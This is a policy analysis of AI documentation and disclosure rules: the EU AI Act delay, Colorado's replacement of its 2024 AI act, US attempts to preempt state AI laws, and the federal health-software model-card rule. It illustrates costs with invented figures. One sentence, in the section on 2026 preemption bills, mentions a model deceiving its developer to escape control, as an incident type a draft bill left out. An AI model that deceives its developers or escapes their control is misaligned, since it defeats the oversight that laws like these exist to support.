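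A delay also disadvantages firms that prepared for the first deadline. A vendor that had signed agreements with all its suppliers by July 2026 paid for them well before its competitors have to. It may recover some of the cost if buyers prefer a better-documented tool, but the lack of detail in answers on GovAI FactSheets suggests that many buyers don't insist on documentation. The same vendor may put off preparing for the next deadline.

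The EU's treatment of sustainability reporting could also give a company a reason to wait. This reporting depends on suppliers too, because a company has to describe effects along its value chain. In April 2025, Directive (EU) 2025/794 gave large companies that had not yet started reporting two more years, again with a fixed date. In December 2025, long before that date, negotiators agreed to limit the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. A manufacturer with 600 employees that had spent the year collecting emissions figures from its suppliers would no longer need them for a report. Its customers and banks might still want the figures, but if the law was its only reason to collect them, it would have done better to wait. The AI Act's high-risk rules could keep their present scope, but the law presented as postponing them also narrows the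 Act by removing machinery from most of it.

### What firms did with the extra time

The effects described so far are predictions based on the law's text and firms' incentives. Measuring them would require data on what vendors and suppliers did before and after the announcement.

The Commission's consultations cannot show how firms reacted to the delay, because both closed in mid-October 2025, a month before the Commission proposed it. The Commission received 513 responses to its call for evidence on the wider digital package and 106 from a panel of small and medium-sized firms, and it reports broad support for simpler rules.

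Law firms' publications are also poor evidence of what companies do. Steptoe, for example, advises against using the extra time to slow down. That may be good advice, but law firms earn money by helping clients prepare, and the publications do not show how many clients followed the advice.

The requests to suppliers that Schnurr reported are more relevant, because he wrote in June 2026, seven months after the Commission proposed the delay. At least some firms were still making requests while the date was undecided. He gave no count, so the number of requests could have been falling, and he wrote before the new dates became law.

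Comparing two kinds of request could help show whether the postponement led vendors to ask for less information. A vendor can ask the same developer for the model description under Article 53, which was never postponed, and for the bias tests it would need for an Article 25(4) agreement, which it cannot yet demand. Researchers with access to a few developers' customer portals could count both kinds of request from before November 2025 until after July 2026. If requests for bias tests fell while requests for model descriptions held steady, the postponement would be the likely cause. If both fell, something else probably reduced vendors' interest, such as a change of supplier or a shortage of staff.

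## Colorado's law on what developers must tell deployers, 2024 to 2027

Colorado postponed its 2024 AI act, SB 24-205, left it unenforced and then replaced it, whereas the EU has so far postponed its comparable high-risk rules once and kept most of their content. The Colorado act would have required firms to assess and manage the risk that AI discriminates in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. It would also have required developers to give deployers the information they needed to do so. Its replacement, SB 26-189, is due to start on 1 January 2027. The new law keeps a duty to share information but drops the duties to assess and manage risk.

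Under Colorado's law, the vendor of the CV tool is a "developer" because it sells the tool, and the employer is a "deployer". The company that trained the underlying model may or may not also be a developer, so this section calls it the "model maker".

### Three start dates

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 despite having doubts about it. In a letter quoted in CompliancePoint's *Colorado Enacts AI Consumer Protections*, he wrote that he was "concerned about the impact this law may have on an industry" important to the state. He encouraged legislators to re-examine the law before its start date of 1 February 2026, so firms knew from the beginning that the text might change.

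The Colorado General Assembly tried to rewrite the law in a special session in August 2025. The *Colorado Artificial Intelligence Sunshine Act* would have replaced the 2024 provisions with rules on "algorithmic decision systems". Legislators could not agree on the bill and changed only the law's start date, to 30 June 2026.

In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop the law, and the US Justice Department intervened against the state. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Attorney General Phil Weiser also confirmed he would not enforce the law over the summer. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. Its sponsors included Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who had also sponsored the 2024 act.

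The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its text does not change the 2024 law's start date. On a literal reading, the 2024 duties came into force on 30 June 2026 and will lapse six months later without anyone having enforced them. If a vendor's contract requires it to comply with all applicable law, the employer might argue that the vendor had to provide the 2024 law's documentation during those months.

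xAI's lawsuit against the old act was still open in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) warned that the case could delay the new act too. Federal pressure on the state also continued after the signing. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a federal proposal that still singled out the 2024 law.

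### What the new act kept and what it dropped

The table compares two Colorado General Assembly bills, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) and *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). In both, "consequential decisions" include those about hiring, lending, housing, insurance and healthcare.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in making it | Technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision |
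| What developers must give deployers | Foreseeable uses; summary of training data; known or reasonably foreseeable limits and discrimination risks; how the developer evaluated the system; what the deployer needs for an impact assessment | Intended uses and known harmful ones; categories of training data, "to the extent known"; known limits and risks; instructions for use, monitoring and human review |
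| Notices after the sale | Discrimination risks, within 90 days of discovery or a credible report, to the attorney general and all known deployers | Material updates and changes to intended use, limits or risk mitigation, "within a reasonable time", to deployers |
| Impact assessments | Deployers, every year and after substantial changes; many small deployers exempt | None |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care by developers and deployers to protect people from algorithmic discrimination; deployers also need a risk-management programme | None |
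| Liability | No new right to sue and no rule for dividing fault | No new right to sue; in discrimination cases, courts divide fault between developer and deployer |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only; a defence for firms that find and fix a violation themselves and follow a recognised risk framework | Attorney general only; usually 60 days to fix a violation after a warning, until 2030 |

The law still requires developers to give deployers documentation, but the documentation can cover less. An employer buying the CV tool in 2027 should learn what it is for, what kinds of data went into it and where the vendor knows it fails. The vendor no longer has to describe how it evaluated the tool or what it did about bias.

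A smaller change in wording could matter as much. The 2024 act covered limits and risks that were "known or reasonably foreseeable", while the 2026 act covers only those that are "known". Suppose the vendor has never compared its rankings across age groups. The 2024 act would have required it to mention age bias, which is a foreseeable risk in a tool trained on past hiring, but under the 2026 act it can truthfully leave this out.

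### Why a duty to assess produces information

Employers could not have complied with the 2024 act without information from their vendors. A company with 400 staff, for example, would have had to complete an impact assessment of the CV tool each year, analysing the risk of discrimination and setting out the tool's known limits and the metrics used to evaluate it. The act therefore required the vendor to supply the necessary documentation "to the extent feasible", through such things as model cards. The vendor would probably have had to ask the model maker for information in turn.

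The new act does not require the employer to complete an assessment. The vendor must still make its documents available, but the employer may never read them or notice if they are vague. The documents could easily contain as little detail as many answers on the GovAI FactSheet.

The vendor also has less incentive to test the tool, because it has a known risk to disclose if it finds that older applicants rank lower, but nothing to report if it never tests. The 2024 act discouraged this, because a vendor that ignored a foreseeable risk would have struggled to show reasonable care. Plural Policy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the act also presumed a developer had used reasonable care if it gave deployers the required information and met the act's other requirements.

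Another clause gives the employer even less reason to ask the developer for information. An employer that rejects an applicant with the tool's help must tell them how to find out the tool's name, version and developer, and the sources of personal data behind the decision. But it owes these details only "to the extent the deployer receives the necessary information from the developer", so it has less to disclose if the developer tells it less.

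This argument has limits. Many employers with fewer than 50 staff would not have had to do impact assessments under the 2024 act, so the change removes little demand from them. Rejected applicants can also still ask for a human review, where commercially reasonable, and the reviewer must have enough information to understand the tool's material limitations and the main factors behind its output. An employer that takes this requirement seriously will have to ask the vendor how the ranking works.

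The attorney general's draft rules could also give employers a strong reason to question their vendors about data. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, describes a version from 6 October that would require employers to identify data sources by name. The state would presume that employers knew which sources their vendors had used, including sources further upstream. The Chamber calls the rule infeasible and wants employers to disclose only categories of source or, at minimum, only the source that supplied them directly, a limit much like the one Schnurr proposes for the EU. Even if the rule survives, information about where data came from will not replace test results by age.

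### The case for a narrower duty

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the new act as an improvement that shifts attention from the technology to its results. This view has some merit, because a vendor can more easily tell whether it has supplied a description of intended uses than whether it has taken reasonable care, which lawyers could dispute for years. Compulsory impact assessments might also have become a formality, as US cybersecurity disclosures seem to have done once every company made them.

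The new act also requires vendors to notify employers directly when the product changes, which the 2024 act largely did not. A "material update" includes a change to the model's parameters that the vendor "knows or reasonably should know" is likely to affect the output in a way that matters to its intended use. The vendor can publish release notes, but it must tell each deployer about them. If the host replaces the model in June and the vendor passes the new version on, the employer should hear about it and can rerun its own tests. Vendors must also keep version numbers and changelogs for at least three years.

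Liability gives the vendor another reason to disclose risks. Rejected applicants can sue under Colorado's existing discrimination law, and the court must then divide fault between vendor and employer. For example, if the vendor knew that the tool marked down older applicants and hid this, a court might assign the vendor 80% of the fault, or $80,000 of a $100,000 award. If the vendor had warned the employer, who used the tool anyway, its share might be 20%, or $20,000.

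But the applicant can also use a written warning as evidence. With these invented shares, warning the employer lowers the vendor's expected cost only if it raises the chance of an award less than fourfold. If the chance rises from 20% to 60%, the expected cost falls from $16,000 to $12,000. If it rises to 90%, the expected cost is $18,000, more than if the vendor had stayed silent. These figures also assume that the vendor knows about the fault. How much legal risk a vendor takes by not testing depends on whether courts treat that as a fault in itself, and the act does not settle this.

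The new act voids contract terms that protect a developer or deployer from liability for its own discriminatory conduct. Without this rule, some vendors might have made the employer promise to cover their losses. Holland & Knight (2026) advises firms to review their AI vendor contracts immediately because of the change. The act makes an exception for a vendor whose customer uses the tool in a way the vendor did not intend, but only if the vendor has met its documentation duties. This exception encourages vendors to document their tools, but also to describe the intended use as narrowly as they can.

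Public enforcement looks weaker. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the act's first budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time post. With so little capacity, the department will probably learn of missing documents mainly when a deployer complains. A vendor that gets a warning normally has 60 days to fix the violation, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This period doesn't reward vendors for looking for problems, as the 2024 act did by limiting the corresponding defence to firms that discovered the violation themselves, for example through testing or user feedback.

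### Reaching the model maker

The vendor can pass on only the information it has, and the act may not cover the company that trained its model. A firm that makes a component is a developer if it designed, marketed or contracted the component for use in a covered tool, but it has no duties if somebody integrated the component without the firm's actual knowledge. A model maker that sells through a cloud host could often rely on this exception. The vendor could remove the exception by notifying the model maker, but the model maker could still argue that it never offered its model for hiring decisions.

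A separate exemption covers a general-purpose chatbot if nobody has marketed, configured or intended it for consequential decisions and its acceptable-use policy forbids such use. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued that this left providers uncertain, because customers may use a chatbot for such decisions on their own initiative. It wanted a general prohibition in the terms of service to be enough to meet the policy requirement. That would be fair to a provider that does not sell to recruiters, but an employer that used the chatbot for hiring anyway would get no documentation, as under the EU's similar exclusion.

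The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would create a category of "midstream developer" for firms that build another firm's covered technology into their own product. Midstream developers would have to make reasonable efforts to obtain the upstream developer's documentation and make it available downstream. One example in the draft is a company that, like the CV vendor, builds an application on other firms' large language models. But if the model maker isn't legally a developer, the law doesn't require it to have any documentation for the vendor to obtain. The draft also cites section 1704 as the source of these documents, but the duty to document is in section 1702, and section 1704 covers deployers' notices.

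The act only requires a vendor to notify the deployer if it withholds information the deployer needs for its notices to consumers. The draft rules would also require the vendor to give a legal basis for withholding the information and to supply a version that satisfies the act without revealing trade secrets, so a vendor could no longer just write "proprietary" when asked about training data.

The draft rules cover testing less fully than their stated purpose suggests. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026), the rules on developers clarify their duty to disclose testing, risks and limitations. The August text calls for instructions on how the employer should monitor the tool, but not for the results of the developer's own tests.

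### What the delays achieved

Some of the extra time went into better drafting. FPF notes that the new act included revisions from the governor's working group on AI policy. The act passed with broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Definitions such as "material update" give vendors and employers specific terms to use in contracts. But legislators made the law clearer partly by removing its most demanding duties, which they could have done in 2025.

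Much of the detail was still unsettled in late 2026. The timetable in the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* ran from informal comments in July to a formal hearing on 26 October. The attorney general must adopt rules on consumers' notices and rights by 1 January 2027, but rules on developers' documentation are optional. No final rules seem to have appeared by early December, so vendors may have only weeks to read them before they apply.

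Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that firms in technology, banking and other industries objected to the short implementation period at the October hearing. The Chamber wants the rules to begin at least twelve months after the final text appears or, failing that, a grace period or staggered dates. The department has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adapt. Crenshaw reasonably objects that the department has not defined these terms and is not bound by its promise. Still, for a vendor with incomplete documentation, the promise may work much like another short pause.

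The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, had the opposite concern. With the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, it called the draft rules a positive step but warned that deployers could use some provisions to evade responsibility. EPIC's Kara Williams made the same argument at the hearing.

It is harder to establish whether the prospect of repeal discouraged preparation. As with the EU's delay, a vendor that doubted the rules would apply had good reason to postpone work that only those rules required. Vendors had grounds for doubt, because the governor had asked for changes on the day he signed the law, legislators had nearly rewritten it in 2025, and a court blocked it two months before its second start date.

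A vendor that had prepared fully for February 2026 can still use most of what it wrote about the CV tool's purpose, training data and known limits. The required documents no longer include its bias tests, though these remain useful in a discrimination case. An employer that had built a complete risk-management programme lost more, because the new act doesn't require one. In hindsight, a product description for customers was the safest thing to prepare, because both versions of the law required it.

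There seems to be no survey of what firms prepared. Companies and trade associations have sued, lobbied and commented on drafts, but this doesn't show whether vendors sent their customers more or fewer documents as the dates moved. From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many actions were brought against developers and deployers, and how many firms failed to correct violations in time. Those figures will measure enforcement better than sharing. Vendors' own records would be more useful, if researchers could see them, because they should contain the update notices each customer received. Even then, a rise in documentation in early 2027 might not be due to Colorado's law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that California's rules on automated decisions begin on the same day as Colorado's, and many vendors sell in both states.

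## The attempts to freeze US state AI laws

While Colorado was rewriting its own AI law, the federal government was trying to stop states from applying such laws. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. It never took effect, so what it would have done to information sharing can only be predicted from its text.

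### What the House passed

The Transparency Coalition, which opposed the ban, reproduces the House text in its *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). The text would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Automated decision systems covered any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analysis whose score or recommendation materially influences a human decision. A tool that ranks CVs easily fits that description, and a scoring formula in a spreadsheet might too.

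The ban applied to enforcement, so states could still have passed AI laws, and existing ones would not have been repealed. As with Colorado's unenforced act, firms could have disputed whether a contract to obey "applicable" law still required the documents.

One exception covered laws whose main purpose and effect was to help firms adopt AI, for example by speeding up permits. Even these laws could not impose design, performance, data-handling, documentation or liability requirements on AI, unless federal law imposed them or a general law treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. The other exception covered any provision whose breach carried a criminal penalty. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, this exception was a late addition before the House vote.

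Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) lists generally applicable laws among the exceptions to the proposed freeze. The text of the freeze is less clear because it joins the conditions for an exception with "and". Under a literal reading, an ordinary consumer-protection law would have been exempt only if its main purpose was also to help firms adopt AI. A court could have avoided that result by holding that such a law does not regulate AI and so needs no exception.

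The Senate's procedure created another difficulty. Under the Byrd rule, a senator can object to a provision in this kind of budget bill if it has little to do with the budget. Overriding a successful objection takes 60 votes, and Republicans had 53 seats. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the moratorium in June so that states would have to comply with it to receive funds from BEAD, a federal broadband programme. A state that expected little broadband money could have kept its AI laws and gone without the funds, so vendors might still have faced different rules in different states.

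Opposition came from both parties. The Transparency Coalition counted 260 Republicans, 259 Democrats and one independent among the state lawmakers who signed a letter against the ban. Baker Botts' *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium* reports that senators considered cutting the period to five years and exempting laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's likenesses. In the end they voted for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that removed the whole provision.

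### Four disclosure duties under the House text

The table shows how the House text would apply to four state laws that Baker Botts' *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update* lists as in force or forthcoming in early 2026.

| Law | Duty | Who receives the information | Frozen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI publish the sources and types of their training data | The public | Yes |
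| California SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models publish risk frameworks and report critical safety incidents | The public and the state | Yes |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Employers give notice when they use AI in employment decisions | Workers | Yes for enforcement by the state, unclear for private lawsuits |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Developers give deployers documentation on a system's uses, limits and discrimination risks | Another firm | Yes |

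None of the four falls under an exception, because each puts a requirement specifically on AI and the penalties and remedies that Baker Botts lists are civil. The ban would have covered SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, because it applied to laws passed at any time during the ten years.

Illinois is the hardest case because its law also lets people sue. The House text would have barred a "State" from enforcing AI laws, and it is unclear whether a state court hearing a worker's claim would have counted as enforcement by the State. Illinois's older ban on job discrimination would probably have survived as a general law, so a rejected applicant might still have been able to sue over biased rankings, but without the right to know that software had produced them.

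Only Colorado's law required one firm to inform another. The other three laws are still of some use in a supply chain, because the CV vendor can read the training-data summary that its model's developer publishes. But the vendor is unlikely to learn from that summary how the model ranks older applicants, and the employer learns nothing from it about the finished tool. In July 2025 the moratorium would therefore have stopped several duties to inform the public and one duty, not yet in force, to inform a customer.

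The freeze would also have covered rules that, like Colorado's impact assessments, give employers a reason to question their vendors. For example, California's regulations on automated decisions require businesses to carry out risk assessments from January 2027, which a freeze would have let them skip.

Some sharing would have continued under the ban. The GovAI FactSheet is voluntary, and a city's contract with its vendor is probably not a "law or regulation", although a statute requiring fact sheets from every bidder might be. The ban also did not apply to federal disclosure rules. Colorado could have kept its documentation duty by making it a crime to withhold the documents. That would have been a strange result for a measure meant to reduce the burden on firms, and vendors facing prosecution would presumably have had their lawyers write the documents.

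### The executive order and the White House framework

Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) quotes House Majority Leader Steve Scalise as saying on 2 December that the bill "wasn't the best place" for the freeze. Nine days later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

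The order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of burdensome state laws and named Colorado's AI law as an example of excessive regulation. Some BEAD broadband money could depend on a state avoiding "onerous" AI laws, which revived the Senate's idea from June without a vote in Congress.

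Disclosure duties were among the order's targets. According to Baker Botts, the Commerce list was to identify laws that make AI alter truthful outputs and laws that compel disclosures in a way that may violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A rule that makes vendors describe their products' faults compels disclosure, but courts would still have to decide whether it violates the First Amendment. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider, but not necessarily adopt, a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. This was the only part of the order that might have replaced the old duties with a new one.

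Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions* lists the areas that the order would leave to the states, including child safety and a state's own purchase and use of AI. A state agency buying the CV tool could therefore still demand test results, while a private employer in the same state might lose its legal right to the same information.

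Only Congress or a court can cancel a state law, so the December executive order did not change vendors' legal duties. Neither did the White House's legislative framework of 20 March 2026. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) describes the framework as asking Congress for a single federal rulebook and placing no immediate obligations on companies. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026), it asked Congress to override state laws on developers' liability and to avoid creating a new federal agency to write AI rules. Liability gives vendors one reason to warn customers, so removing it without requiring disclosure instead could reduce information sharing even if every state's documentation rules stayed in force.

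### Whether the threat changed anything

A threat can affect legislators and companies even if it never becomes law. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* reports that the administration put direct political pressure on Republican allies in Florida and Utah, besides issuing the order and seeking preemption in Congress. This shows that the White House tried to influence state bills, but showing that it succeeded would require comparing the bills before and after the pressure and ruling out local reasons for the changes.

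Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead with New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* points out that the order can "chill" state legislation. The law firm also says that states seemed ready to follow Colorado with broad AI laws in 2025 and then turned to narrower ones. It does not attribute this shift to the federal government, and much of the shift came before the December order, which is a reason for caution about linking the two. Colorado's retreat followed a lawsuit that the Justice Department joined, but the state's governor had wanted changes since 2024.

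There is also evidence that the threat had little effect. California enacted SB 53 less than three months after the Senate vote, while supporters of preemption were still looking for another bill to attach it to. Legislators across the country introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, up from about 700 the year before. Those totals don't show how many sponsors dropped a documentation requirement to avoid a fight, the change that would matter most here.

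The published record on firms is mostly advice to them. Loeb & Loeb told clients to keep complying, because rebuilding an abandoned programme could cost more than maintaining it. Baker Botts advised preparing for the strictest state's rules. Nobody seems to have measured whether vendors sent customers fewer documents, either while Congress was considering the moratorium or after the order.

### The argument from conflicting state laws

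Supporters of the moratorium said it would end a confusing patchwork of state laws and give Congress room to legislate, as Hendrix and Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*. "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states," Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025).

This argument deserves to be taken seriously for information sharing. A vendor that sells in ten states with ten different forms pays lawyers ten times to describe the same tool. Differing requirements also make firms cautious. If one state asks for "known" limits and another for "reasonably foreseeable" ones, a sentence written for the second state could become evidence in a lawsuit in the first. With one national form, a model developer could prepare a single set of test results for all its customers, and each vendor would know what to ask for.

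Yet most of these benefits come from having a single rule, which a freeze does not provide. Suppose, using invented figures, that the vendor must prepare ten state forms at $8,000 each, and that one national form would cost $15,000. Replacing the state forms with the national one would save $65,000 of the $80,000 total, about four-fifths. A freeze would save all $80,000, but only because the vendor would write no document at all. If the vendor has 200 customers, the freeze is the better policy only if the document is worth less than $75 to each of them, ignoring its value to applicants.

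The best-known estimate of the savings comes from CCIA, a technology trade association, which calculated that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035 (S&P Global, 2025). CCIA expects the savings to come from cheaper procurement and from extra tax revenue as AI raises productivity. Its chief economist credits "federal preemption" of discriminatory state rules. A national standard that replaced those rules would also be preemption, so the estimate doesn't settle the choice between a pause and a national standard.

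State laws may also conflict less than the word "patchwork" implies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared three leading state bills on the most powerful models, from California, New York and Michigan, and found that all three required large developers to publish their safety and security protocols. The details differed, but one careful document might have met most of the requirements. Baker Botts's advice to build around the strictest state relies on similar overlap. It would fail if one state banned what another required, and supporters of a freeze would have a stronger case if they could show many such conflicts among disclosure duties. Many of the state laws that Loeb & Loeb describes concern deepfakes, chatbots and other matters largely unrelated to what vendors tell employers.

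By early 2026 Congress had passed only one standalone law touching on AI, the Take It Down Act on intimate images published without consent. State laws had not prevented it from passing more, contrary to the claim that Congress needed room to legislate. A ten-year freeze might even have made a federal law less likely, because companies would have had relief from state rules without having to accept anything in return.

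Opponents replied that freezing state laws without creating a federal duty would remove the only existing rules. For information sharing between vendors and employers, this was slightly overstated in 2025, since Colorado's duty had not yet taken effect and private contracts would have survived. But a freeze would have hurt small buyers most, because it would have blocked state laws for ten years, and small buyers usually rely on such laws for terms they cannot negotiate themselves.

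*The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that transparency duties must cover the entire AI supply chain. It also argues that weak federal rules that block stronger state ones would be as harmful as no rules. The second claim seems too strong here, because an employer in a state with no AI law would gain from even a basic federal right to a tool's test results. An employer in Colorado could lose, however, if the federal right was narrower than the state's and displaced it.

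Congress could avoid that loss by setting a minimum that states may exceed. Vendors would still face some differences between states, so the choice is partly between having a single form and letting states ask for more. A national document with a common core and short state supplements would probably keep most of the saving.

### Preemption bills in 2026

The 2026 bills moved towards that arrangement. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state laws for three years. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it would have imposed federal duties in exchange, on developers of the most powerful models. State lawmakers were still worried, according to Route Fifty's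 *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

The draft's preemption may have been broader than its duties. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override several state laws on developers, including three on frontier models. If those had included Colorado's documentation duty, the CV vendor's customers would have lost their right to information, and the federal duties would not have replaced it because they applied only to much larger companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident was broader than the state laws' in not requiring actual harm, but narrower in leaving out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier safety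 but judged it harmful on balance because of the preemption.

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the text in July and renamed it the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office said the bill now preempted state law only on the catastrophic risks it regulated, leaving consumer protection, privacy and procurement to the states. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said it would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. The bill's supporters also objected to a patchwork of state laws, but they used the argument to defend a common rule. In a press release collected by Capitol Releases, Representative Scott Peters praised "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards, instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

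Proposals for broader preemption continued. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. In October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Democrats feared Republicans would push through their own bill between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January.

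By 4 December three frontier AI proposals were before Congress, and none would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a draft SAFE AI Act with one Republican backer, and a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan without Obernolte's formal support. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. They concern what the largest developers must prove to the government or outside evaluators, so states and contracts would still mostly determine how a CV vendor informs an employer.

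Those states may soon ask for more. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress, took full control of six more state governments and now hold 30 governorships. They think states may move faster than Congress. If they are right, vendors will probably have to fill in several more state forms before there is a national one.

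## US hospital software: a disclosure rule in force, then removed

A federal rule already required AI disclosures in one industry while Congress was debating whether to stop states from requiring them. Since January 2025, companies that sell certified health-record software with a predictive tool have had to give users 31 facts about the tool, such as the data used to train it and how well it performs. That duty is due to end on 28 December 2026, after almost two years in force. By contrast, no authority has yet enforced Colorado's documentation duty or the EU's high-risk rules.

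The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, issued the rule in late 2023. It is called HTI-1, after the series title "Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability". ONC calls the 31 facts "source attributes", and both sides of the later dispute also call them a model card.

### The card for a sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection that needs quick treatment. Many hospitals use software that reads patients' vital signs and test results and alerts staff when sepsis looks likely. HTI-1 sorted the attributes of such a tool into nine groups, listed in The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). The entries in the last column describe an invented alert.

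| Group | What the developer had to describe | Entry for the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | Who built the tool, who paid for it, what it produces | Built and funded by the record-software vendor; gives a risk score from 0 to 100 |
| Purpose | Intended use, patients and users | Adults on general wards; prompts a nurse to examine the patient |
| Uses to avoid | Unsuitable settings, known risks and limits | Not for children; many false alarms after major surgery |
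| Development | Training data and inputs | Hospital stays at three city teaching hospitals; age and sex are inputs |
| Fairness process | Steps taken to find and reduce bias | Compared missed cases by sex and race |
| External validation | Tests on data from elsewhere, and who ran them | Not available |
| Performance | Measures of accuracy and fairness | Catches 60% of cases; one alert in five is correct |
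| Maintenance | How the developer monitors the tool over time | Accuracy check every six months |
| Updates | How often the developer revises and corrects the tool | Retrained once a year |

A small rural hospital could use these entries to decide whether to switch the alert on. Suppose 50 of its next 1,000 patients develop sepsis. At the stated performance, the alert would catch 30 and miss 20. It would go off 150 times in total, and 120 of those alarms would be false. The hospital could judge whether its nurses have time for that many. It would also learn that the developer trained the tool in city teaching hospitals, which is a good reason to test it on rural patients first.

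The "not available" entry would have been lawful. HTI-1 required developers to disclose any outside tests they had, but it did not require such tests or set a minimum accuracy.

TechTarget's *Epic Sepsis Prediction Model Lacks Clinical Decision Support Timeliness* reports on a study of a sepsis model from Epic, whose record software had 42% of the US acute-care market in 2024. The model was more accurate than three simpler scoring methods at high thresholds, but it gave warnings later and missed more cases. TechTarget also covered a meta-analysis that found modest real-world performance across several of Epic's tools. A single accuracy figure on a card would not have shown a hospital whether the warnings come early enough to help.

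HTI-1 also required developers to analyse and reduce each tool's risks, including risks to safety, fairness and privacy, and to publish a summary of what they did. Anyone could read the summary, while the 31 attributes were for users of the software.

### How a voluntary certificate became hard to refuse

ONC runs a voluntary certification programme for health software, so a vendor may sell an uncertified product. But Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays hospitals less if they do not use certified software. Medicare's payment rules refer to a basic set of functions called the "Base EHR" (electronic health record), and HTI-1 added its decision-support requirements to that set. A vendor that refused to supply model cards would therefore have put its customers' Medicare income at risk. According to the National Law Review, more than 96% of hospitals and 78%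 of office-based physicians use certified software.

Small hospitals gained most from the disclosure requirement. A 25-bed hospital has little hope of negotiating disclosure terms with a company like Epic, but HTI-1 entitled it to information on the same 31 attributes as a national chain.

ONC's *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023) explains that the certificate covered the record software, not the predictive tools inside it. Certified software could show a user the attributes of a sepsis alert, but certification did not mean that anyone had checked whether the alert worked.

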